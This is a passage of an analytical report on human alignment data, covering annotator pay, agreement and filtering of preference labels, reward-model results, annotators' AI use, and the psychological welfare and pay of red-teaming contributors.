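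Small academic studies can often afford the increase too. If the hate-speech annotators had all lived in Britain outside London, paying them the Living Wage Foundation's rate of £13.45 an hour would have raised the bill from $416 to about $622. A research group that budgets for this in its grant application might collect somewhat fewer labels, but it can still run the study.

### Is human data more expensive than compute?

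*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It values the text by its length and uses a wage of $3.85 an hour, a median of minimum wages. Even at that rate, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. At $25 an hour, the estimates would be about six and a half times as high.

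This is strong evidence that a developer could not afford to commission a normal pretraining corpus at a living wage. That matters for the model-level claim, but alignment data can still be affordable because there is so much less of it. Valuing data by length also makes little sense for preference comparisons, where the contributor may read 1,000 words and record a single number.

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, make a comparison closer to alignment data. They found that the combined estimated 2024 revenue of large data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

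That ratio overstates data's share of a developer's budget. The revenue includes sales to all of the vendors' customers, while the computing cost covers only the final training runs of selected models, leaving out failed experiments, other research and data centre construction. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale earned about $870 million in 2024, but SemiAnalysis puts it above $1.4 billion. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports rough estimates of more than $10 billion in spending on training data in 2025, mostly by about five companies.

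Zhu and Kang also describe two models whose developers published training costs. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human-made data would have cost $14 million, 28 times the cost of the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same rate. These are estimates of what it would cost to replace the data with human work, and developers may have paid far less. Still, they make it plausible that data could cost more than the final stage of training, especially when each example needs an expert.

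As with Mercor's revenue, a high total does not show that every contributor earns a living wage. The cost of fair pay depends mainly on lower-paid contributors, since most specialists' advertised rates are already well above a living wage. For specialists, the main expense would be paying for the hours that vendors don't currently pay for.

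## Measuring the quality of the labels

A developer can pay every contributor a living wage and still get labels that are too inconsistent or too narrow to be useful. Researchers usually judge label quality by how often different people give the same label, and by how well a reward model trained on the labels picks the better answer. A good dataset should also cover the preferences of the people the model will serve, but neither measure can show whether it does.

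### Agreement between annotators

Two people who choose between answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement rises above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. According to Jin and colleagues, earlier studies of preference data commonly reported raw agreement of 60% to 75%. If each answer was equally likely to be chosen, that corresponds to a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.5.

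Kappa can be low even when annotators have done nothing wrong. If two people each pick answer A 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of comparisons by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. Something similar probably happened with the coherence ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa reached only 0.428 even after heavy filtering.

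On a scale from 0 to 4, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4. Quadratic weighting weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so the disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the average squared gap divided by the average squared gap expected by chance. If these averages are 0.6 and 2, weighted kappa is 0.7. Annotators can reach a high weighted kappa while often differing by a point, so it isn't directly comparable with unweighted kappa.

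### How filtering raises agreement

For HelpSteer2, Scale AI recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States, and at least three of them rated each answer. *HelpSteer2* reports that agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was initially 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale then clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to rate an answer to an unclear prompt. They added up to two more annotators when the first three disagreed widely, kept the three closest ratings, and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the remaining cases of wide disagreement, about 10% of the samples, raised it to 0.791. About half of all the annotations were left out of the final dataset.

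Some of this increase reflects better work, but selection alone can produce high agreement. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers. At least three will always match, so a builder who keeps the three most similar judgments will report perfect agreement even though every choice was random.

The effect is also large on real data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published direct comparisons that annotators had made alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. The raw comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgments and dropping comparisons where even those were far apart raised it to 0.843. Also dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878, although no annotator had changed a judgment.

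Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers the second. The filter keeps only 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the first, one of them strongly.

HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to strict recruitment and partly to the same kind of filtering, so it is comparable with the earlier dataset's 0.878 and not with the raw 0.489. To compare vendor and crowd data more fairly, Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa before filtering and got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, whose annotators came through Prolific. The vendor's annotators still agreed with each other more, but the gap is much smaller than it would be using the published figure of 0.791. The two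 projects also used different prompts and rating scales.

Filtering can be worthwhile, because a reward model learns little from a comparison on which people are evenly split. But filtering makes fair pay more expensive. The budget of $647,000 for 40,000 comparisons is based on discarding a fifth of the data. Discarding half, as NVIDIA and Scale did, would raise the cost to about $1.04 million.

### What the labels teach a reward model

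HelpSteer3's best-known results are 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one containing a deliberate error, sometimes a single wrong word. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. When NVIDIA published the results in May 2025, the best scores previously reported for reward models were 70.1% and 64.3%. Liu and colleagues had the leading open reward model later that year.

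The two HelpSteer3 scores come from different reward models, trained on labels from different vendors. Wang and colleagues also used each one to train an assistant, which they tested on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

| Labels used | Weighted kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard score of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, science and programming (Scale AI) | 0.894 to 0.897 | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
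| Languages other than English (Translated) | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |

The reward model trained on the labels with the lower kappa scored higher on RM-Bench, despite being trained on a quarter as many comparisons. One reason is that the model trained on Scale's labels was more easily misled by length. It picked a short correct answer 84.6% of the time when the wrong answer was also short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was long. The other model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

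Yet the assistant trained with the RM-Bench winner improved much less, from 62.4 to 69.8. Some of the difference could come from a flaw in the test, because an AI model judges Arena Hard and may also favor longer answers. Still, a builder who chose a vendor by kappa or by one benchmark could easily choose the wrong vendor for the builder's purpose.

The vendors' habits may also have affected the labels. Scale's annotators often rated one answer as clearly better, while Translated's gave milder ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train its annotators to be more decisive. The prompts in other languages may also have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the answers.

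### Whether crowd and volunteer labels are worse

Wang and colleagues rate both HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant as low quality. They blame weak models, simple prompts, and limited checks on the crowdworkers and volunteers. The point about weak models applies mainly to HH-RLHF, because OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote most of the assistant's replies.

*HelpSteer2* provides some evidence that helps distinguish between these explanations. NVIDIA trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, an older benchmark. Its "Chat" category mostly requires telling good answers from bad ones, and "Chat-Hard" requires telling excellent answers from good ones.

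| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Vendor's annotators, at least three per answer | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% |
| HelpSteer | Vendor's annotators, one per answer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% |

The original HelpSteer did worst overall, even though its annotators came from Scale and had passed a training course, so hiring through a vendor did not guarantee good labels. HH-RLHF's crowdworker labels worked well for telling good answers from bad ones, and had the highest score of the four datasets on that measure.

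NVIDIA used the same vendor for HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 but changed almost everything else. For HelpSteer2, it used answers from many models instead of one, took prompts from real conversations, collected more ratings and filtered them. The overall score rose by almost 23 points, but the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The comparison also somewhat favours HelpSteer2, because NVIDIA was testing its own dataset and reused the training settings it had chosen for HelpSteer2.

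Replacing human labelers with a model did not solve the problem either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small Llama 2 model did little better than guessing on Chat-Hard, whether it was trained on HH-RLHF or on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

Recruitment probably matters more when people have little time to learn the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 American crowdworkers each classify 20 texts, using instructions from published studies. They agreed with the human coders less than language models did, on both easy and difficult tasks. But people have hardly started to learn the task after 20 texts, so the experiment is better evidence against brief, untrained work than against recruiting through a platform.

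Volunteers' work looks weaker when used as demonstrations. NVIDIA trained one copy of Llama 3 70B to imitate OpenAssistant's conversations and another to imitate a set that was about 93% model-written. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scores answers out of ten, the copy trained on OpenAssistant averaged 6.75 and the other 7.96. The gap was wider on a test that corrects for answer length. *HelpSteer2* attributes the gap to the uneven quality of the volunteers' replies, which is plausible because anyone could contribute.

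NVIDIA's verdict therefore fairly describes how useful the two datasets are today, but it is weak evidence against the people who made them. A builder who recruits directly could pay several people to judge each comparison, use answers from strong models and train the annotators properly.

### Error or a real difference of opinion

Filtering out disagreement makes sense if it comes from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues looked at comparisons on which annotators had clearly split, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 before filtering. They then examined samples from each dataset to find out why. Several causes could apply to the same comparison:

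| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt, with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer, which some annotators may have missed | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Two annotators can disagree about which answer is better and both be right, because one may want a quick suggestion and the other a careful comparison.

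Reward models mostly fail to learn that such cases are contested. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings. It predicted a gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when annotators agreed, and still predicted a gap of 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The assistant then learns to satisfy one side as if everyone agreed. Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer and learn from every annotator's rating.

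Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that builders should preserve this variety for its own sake. They recommend publishing every annotator's label and choosing annotators as carefully as a pollster chooses a sample. When a system must give a single answer, they suggest keeping the minority's reasons on record, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

When people disagree about whether an answer should be long or short, no single reply will suit everyone, but a developer who knows about the disagreement can have the assistant ask what the user wants or let users set a preference. Averaging makes sense for factual questions, where a dissenting annotator has usually missed something. Telling the two cases apart is difficult in practice, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Written justifications help because they show whether an annotator is expressing a preference, such as "too long",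 or making a claim that can be checked, such as "the date is wrong".

The way vendors measure label quality also affects working conditions. A vendor that removes annotators who often disagree with their colleagues will catch careless people, but it may also dismiss someone for preferring short answers.

### When all the answers are alike

A dataset can include every annotator's opinion and still miss what many people want if none of the replies shown to annotators offers it. For example, a grieving person who would like a chatbot to mention faith can't express that by choosing among four secular replies.

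*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the study, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent two opposite values and a balance between them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

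The researchers analysed the choices on two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People in all five countries varied widely on both. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The bias was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese.

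The 41% is the share of people whose average scores fell in the region that the models' answers covered. The main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so the figure may understate how happy some people are with current chatbots. It also depends on an AI judge that classified the models' answers, with an accuracy of 80% to 91% on examples that the researchers had labelled. But even a generous correction would leave many people without an answer that reflects their values.

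The PRISM dataset has paid contributors born in 75 countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took its prompts and used an AI judge to choose the answer that best fitted a particular value, such as tradition. They then fine-tuned models on those choices. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the versions without fine-tuning only about half the time. The answers were too similar for the models to learn much from the choices. Broad recruitment can't capture different values if the answers don't let annotators choose between those values.

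The researchers fixed this by asking one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, instead of asking for four separate answers. The proportion of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. These improvements were very large, but the experiment simulated people's choices and covered only two kinds of difference.

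Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers to a prompt and then continued the conversation with their own messages. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can study how annotators disagree. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

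Meta hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Even the lowest rate is above the average American living wage in 2022. Quality checks included a training phase, attention tests and human audits of the written explanations. Whether the dataset-level claim holds for this dataset depends on what the annotators agreed to, whether the hourly rate covered all their time, and who wrote the opening prompts that Meta supplied. But Community Alignment has almost six times as many comparisons as HelpSteer3-Preference, so good advertised pay is compatible with a large public dataset.

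### Whether better pay or clearer instructions help

The evidence on whether higher pay improves label quality is mixed. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) summarises studies that found higher quality with higher pay, others that found no change, and one in which quality rose up to a point and then fell. Higher pay may fail to improve quality because people who earn more come to see their work as worth more, and so have no extra reason to try harder.

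Clear instructions seem to matter more. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people on Prolific to judge from photographs of the entrances whether a wheelchair user could get into each of 100 buildings. They randomly assigned each participant detailed rules, incomplete rules or a general standard. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

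| Condition | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Similar to detailed rules |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |
| Detailed rules and bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 seconds |

Detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points and the time taken by 15%. The bonus raised accuracy by only about 2 points and the time taken by 27%, and it could add two-thirds to the base pay. Part of the rules' advantage comes from how the researchers scored the answers. For instance, a ramp needed a handrail to count as accessible, and only people with the detailed rules knew this. Most annotation projects work the same way, though, since annotators can't follow a client's preferences without knowing what they are. The results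 apply less to judging chatbot answers, where no rule can settle every case.

An older study, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), found a clearer benefit from pay. It randomly assigned 800 Mechanical Turk workers to four payment schemes for a spot-the-difference task. Higher pay alone led to better work. An unexpected bonus did not have the same effect, so gratitude was probably not the reason. The researchers concluded that people were trying harder to make sure their work was accepted. If so, some of the improvement came from the fear of not being paid.

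*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) reports an experiment with 2,471 workers in the United States and India. Some were told that their image labels would help medical research, some got no explanation, and some were told that the researchers would throw the labels away. Compared with workers who got no explanation, those who thought they were helping medical research did more work, with no significant change in quality, and those who thought their labels would be thrown away did worse work. Vendors who hide a project's purpose may therefore be getting less work from their annotators.

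Higher pay therefore does not reliably make labels more accurate. The reason to pay a living wage is fairness, and a builder who also wants better labels should spend time on the guidelines.

### Annotators who use AI

Paid annotators can now ask a chatbot to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated text. That share could be too high, because people worried about the problem were more likely to take part, or too low, because others may have failed to notice it. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34%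 of Prolific participants admitted using it to answer open-ended questions.

If an annotator secretly pastes in ChatGPT's opinion, the label no longer records a human preference. It also brings another model into the dataset without the builder's knowledge, which undermines the model-level claim. These figures all concern written answers. AI use could be even harder to spot in preference comparisons, which may need only a click and so leave no writing style to examine.

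Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that AI use cannot yet be detected reliably. Automated detectors become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or co-writes it with a model. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 relied on a writing style that seemed artificial and 28 on unusually fast work. Only five had used a detector. Despite this uncertainty, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment.

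Even a fairly good AI detector would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 300 of 1,000 annotators use AI, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 240 people correctly and 70 wrongly, so more than a fifth of those flagged would have done their own work. People who write in a formal or formulaic style may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

Preventing contributors from using AI is safer than punishing them for it, although no method prevents it completely. Researchers can disable copying and pasting or show the text as an image, and Prolific offers its own authenticity checks for written answers. Some survey respondents thought fair pay, meaningful tasks and realistic deadlines reduce AI use. When authenticity is essential, a smaller, supervised group may be the only dependable choice.

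A complete ban on AI assistance isn't always sensible. Liu and colleagues got their most useful human labels from annotators who could consult AI assistants. Using an assistant to check a fact or correct grammar is reasonable if the annotator discloses it. But AI help defeats the purpose when the question is which answer the annotator prefers.

### Checking quality without withholding pay

A builder can keep bad labels out of the dataset and still pay for the time people spent on them:

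1. **Time a well-paid pilot.** *I'm Not Mad* (2021) describes paying a high rate in the pilot, then setting the task rate so that about 75% of the pilot tasks would have earned more than the hourly target. The researchers repeated this during the project.
2. **Fix the instructions first.** Several people judge the same 50 comparisons and explain their choices. The builder adds rules for the cases that confused them, with worked examples. *DialCrowd 2.0* cites evidence that examples with explanations improve labels more than hidden test questions do.
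3. **Reward people for passing checks.** For *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 Prolific annotators each judged nine pairs of answers, two of which were checks with a known result. Everyone who got both right earned a bonus, and those people were also more accurate on the other seven. The checks should test facts or instructions, since a matter of taste has no correct answer.
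4. **Wait for enough evidence.** A careful annotator who gets 90% of checks right will miss at least one of two 19% of the time. Over 20 checks, the same person will get about 18 right, while someone clicking at random will get about ten.
5. **Look into disagreements.** Another annotator reads the justifications and records whether the cause was a mistake, an unclear prompt or a difference in taste. The builder corrects or removes the mistakes and keeps the differences in taste.
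6. **Ask about AI use without threatening pay.** Annotators say which tools they used and for what. The builder can leave those labels out, but pays for them.
7. **Limit future work instead of past pay.** Someone who keeps failing checks gets paid retraining. If that doesn't help, the builder stops offering tasks, explains why and allows an appeal to a person.
8. **Publish the unfiltered results.** The dataset includes each annotator's label, kappa before and after filtering, and the share of paid work that the builder discarded.

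This procedure works better with a steady workforce. HelpSteer3's annotators contributed an average of 19 retained ratings each, too few to include 20 checks. Some dishonest people will also get paid before anyone notices. If careless work takes up 5% of the paid hours, it costs about $32,000 of the $647,000 budget.

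## Collecting red-teaming data without harming contributors

To collect red-teaming data, a developer needs people to write hostile messages, read the model's replies and judge how harmful they are. Consent is harder to obtain for this work than for any other alignment data. A consent form can list the topics, but contributors cannot know beforehand how a particular text will affect them, or for how long.

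*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming also carries a risk that content moderation does not. Moderators review what other people have posted, while red-teamers have to play someone who wants to cause harm, such as a white supremacist, and keep going until the model cooperates. This could lead to moral injury, the guilt and shame people feel after acting against their own moral beliefs. Much of the evidence is by analogy. For example, in a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Their reaction was weaker when she communicated only in text, as a chatbot does.

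People can still agree to a risk of unknown size, as volunteers in medical trials do. But they need to be able to stop without losing money as soon as they learn more about it.

### OpenAI and Sama

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects such text, which it later added to ChatGPT. The workers read disturbing material but did not have to provoke a model into producing it.

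Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed several of the findings:

| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and managers repeatedly refused one worker's requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

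OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings, equipment and supervisors. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

All four workers interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of something he had read. Four interviews are too few to show how common this was among the roughly three dozen people on the project. But even by Sama's figures, the workers were paid less than $4 an hour to read this material.

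Sama's pay structure also made it costly to refuse explicit material. Most of the workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling it. Moving to ordinary labelling would have cut their income by 29%. Most of them lost the bonus when Sama ended the project in February 2022, eight months early, and some lost their jobs.

Sama said it withdrew because OpenAI had asked for images in some illegal categories for a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said their managers attributed the withdrawal to an article by Perrigo that month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

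A builder could avoid this problem by offering shorter days instead of a bonus. If six hours of disturbing work paid the same as eight hours of ordinary labelling, contributors could switch between them without losing income.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attempts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset that Anthropic collected between November 2021 and June 2022 from 324 people in the United States, 307 recruited through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Participants tried to make an assistant behave badly, chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated their own success at the end. Anthropic used their choices to train a reward model.

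Mechanical Turk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. At two sets an hour, they earned $15 to $19, which met or exceeded California's minimum wage of $15 but was less than the average American living wage of about $25. Upwork freelancers received at least $20 an hour. Both groups earned many times more than Sama's workers.

Anthropic asked professionals who manage exposure to harmful content how to protect the participants. The instructions explained the purpose of the research, disclosed that Anthropic might publish the conversations without names, and warned people about what they might see. They encouraged people to choose topics within their own tolerance, and no topic was compulsory. The weak point was withdrawal, because the dataset's documentation mentions ways to contact the researchers but no procedure for removing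 a contribution, and it says the published version will not change.

Anthropic took more precautions when it asked people to review conversations that others had written. It gave this work only to Upwork freelancers, paid them by the hour and set no quotas. Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it, and they could talk to one another and the researchers on Slack. Fifteen of them answered an optional survey a total of 49 times. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive.

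These results are encouraging, but anyone who found the work upsetting could have quit before the survey or ignored it. The ratings also don't cover the much larger group who wrote the attacks, though Ganguli and colleagues report that those workers generally enjoyed the task too.

About 50 people made 80% of the red-teaming attempts, an average of roughly 620 each. Paying by the task encouraged this volume. Some Mechanical Turk workers reused one template with a few words changed, which earned them more per hour but gave Anthropic repetitive data.

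### What the work does to people

As of late 2024, there was little empirical research on how red-teaming affects people, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Studies of content workers often include only a few red-teamers. For example, in *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people, nine of whom did red-teaming, and interviewed 22, seven of whom did. Pendse and colleagues cite red-teamers' accounts of nightmares, intrusive thoughts and persistent guilt, which show that serious harm can happen but not how often.

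The most direct measurements come from South Korea, where Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to those from universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice, and answered psychological questionnaires before and after. Their distress rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their own group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

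Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The researchers had warned everyone about the content, obtained their consent twice and excluded applicants with signs of trauma. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were helping to protect their community. People can find this work both worthwhile and distressing, so a developer can't treat enthusiasm as evidence that it is harmless. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers took their last measurements the same day, so it is unclear how long the distress lasted.

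The best evidence on longer exposure comes from studies of content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied one international group of moderators and one in the United States. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed about 80% of the moderators at one company.

| Study | People | Measure | Result |
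|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 166 moderators, recruited mainly in Asia and Latin America | Questionnaires | 25.9% above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 48.5% above the cutoff for depression |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 19 American moderators and 26 data labellers or technology support workers | Clinical interviews | Current PTSD in one moderator, current mood disorders in three, and neither in the comparison group |
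| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators in several countries | Questionnaires | 24.4% with moderate to severe distress |

Questionnaires can greatly overstate how many people have a diagnosable illness. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff, but only one met the criteria when trained interviewers assessed them. Neither study tested people before they took the job, so the work may not have caused all of these problems. In the interviews, the moderators still had more severe symptoms than people with similar incomes and education who did other data or support work.

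Some published figures are much higher. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey led by Spence in which 93.1% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. But Spence and DeMarco give the figure from Spence's earlier research as 34.6%, which is safer to use.

### Which protections have evidence behind them

Content warnings are the most common protection, but they do not seem to reduce distress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023) finds that they have no effect on people's emotional response to the material. *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that research, reports that this held across nine studies. In five studies, people who had read a warning were more anxious before seeing the material. Another five found that people viewed the material about as often with a warning as without one. Builders still have to warn contributors by topic so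 that contributors can give informed consent, but they can't count the warning as protection from harm.

Some indirect evidence supports a right to skip tasks. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could adjust the blur on disturbing images with a slider. They finished in a better mood than people who saw the images unblurred, but people given a fixed blur did not. Control may therefore matter more than the blur itself. A right to skip gives contributors similar control, provided that skipping doesn't reduce their pay. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, and one person stopped ten minutes before the end.

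There is less evidence that softening the text helps. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people moderate 100 hateful comments. Some saw versions that hid the target or replaced offensive phrases with milder ones. Compared with people who read the originals, they rated the comments as less severe and judged them about as accurately, but felt no better and no less tired. In interviews, many said the system had helped, which is a good reason to measure protections' effects as well as ask whether people like them.

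Two studies support limiting exposure to distressing content, although their findings seem to conflict. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who encountered such content every day scored four to five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who encountered it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and hours of exposure per day. But most of their participants spent about four hours a day or less on such content, possibly because employers already limited it, so the study could not show what happens at eight hours. Together, the results suggest that whole days away from the material may help more than trimming an hour from each day, though neither study randomly assigned schedules.

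Counselling may help with some symptoms. Moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. A builder should therefore pay for counsellors who do not report to the vendor, and count the sessions as working time so that people don't have to choose between attending a session and meeting a production target.

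Confidentiality agreements can also cause harm. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people had more severe symptoms of depression and PTSD. This may be because unwell people talk less, but a builder loses little by letting red-teamers discuss the general nature of their work, and how it affects them, with friends and therapists.

None of these studies tests whether paid recovery time improves mental health. The argument for paying is fairness, because the work is what makes the recovery time necessary. If each 45 minutes of red-teaming comes with a 15-minute break and a 15-minute conversation about how it went, and that half hour is unpaid, an advertised rate of $25 an hour becomes $15 an hour.

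Paying contributors for recovery time is affordable. Collecting a dataset as large as Anthropic's takes about 3,900 hours at ten conversations an hour. Wages at $25 an hour come to $97,400, or $162,000 with paid recovery time on the same pattern. Adding 50% for overhead brings the total to about $244,000, compared with the at least $60,000 that Anthropic's crowdworkers cost.

### Hourly pay and prizes

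Some developers run public competitions or bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a safeguard meant to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, reported that 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four winners shared $55,000.

Expected pay in the contest was $14.86 an hour, less than Anthropic's Upwork freelancers had earned in 2022. Participants spent about 11 hours on average, and 335 of the 339 earned nothing. Expected pay also falls as models become safer, because people need more hours to find each flaw. Hourly work pays people whether or not they find a flaw, and the median advertised rate in the United States is $90.

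There is a good argument for short competitions about computer security or chemistry. Defenders can say that entrants take part for the challenge, the reputation and the chance to make AI safer. Many also have other jobs and can stop whenever they like, so their consent is freer than that of a worker who needs the next task. The argument is much weaker when the material is abusive, because a prize rewards people for continuing after they should have taken a break, and the losers will have read the same disturbing replies as the winners.

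A contest like Anthropic's does not meet the fair pay standard, even if everyone who entered was happy with the terms. A developer could meet the standard by paying entrants a living wage for a limited number of hours and offering prizes on top. It would need to cap the number of entrants, but it could still reward unusually good ideas.

### What models can take over

Models can already do much of the routine red-teaming. In Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI experiments, models wrote most of the harmful prompts and judged the replies. Models have since become far more capable, so a developer could probably automate most attempts to elicit familiar insults, threats or dangerous advice.

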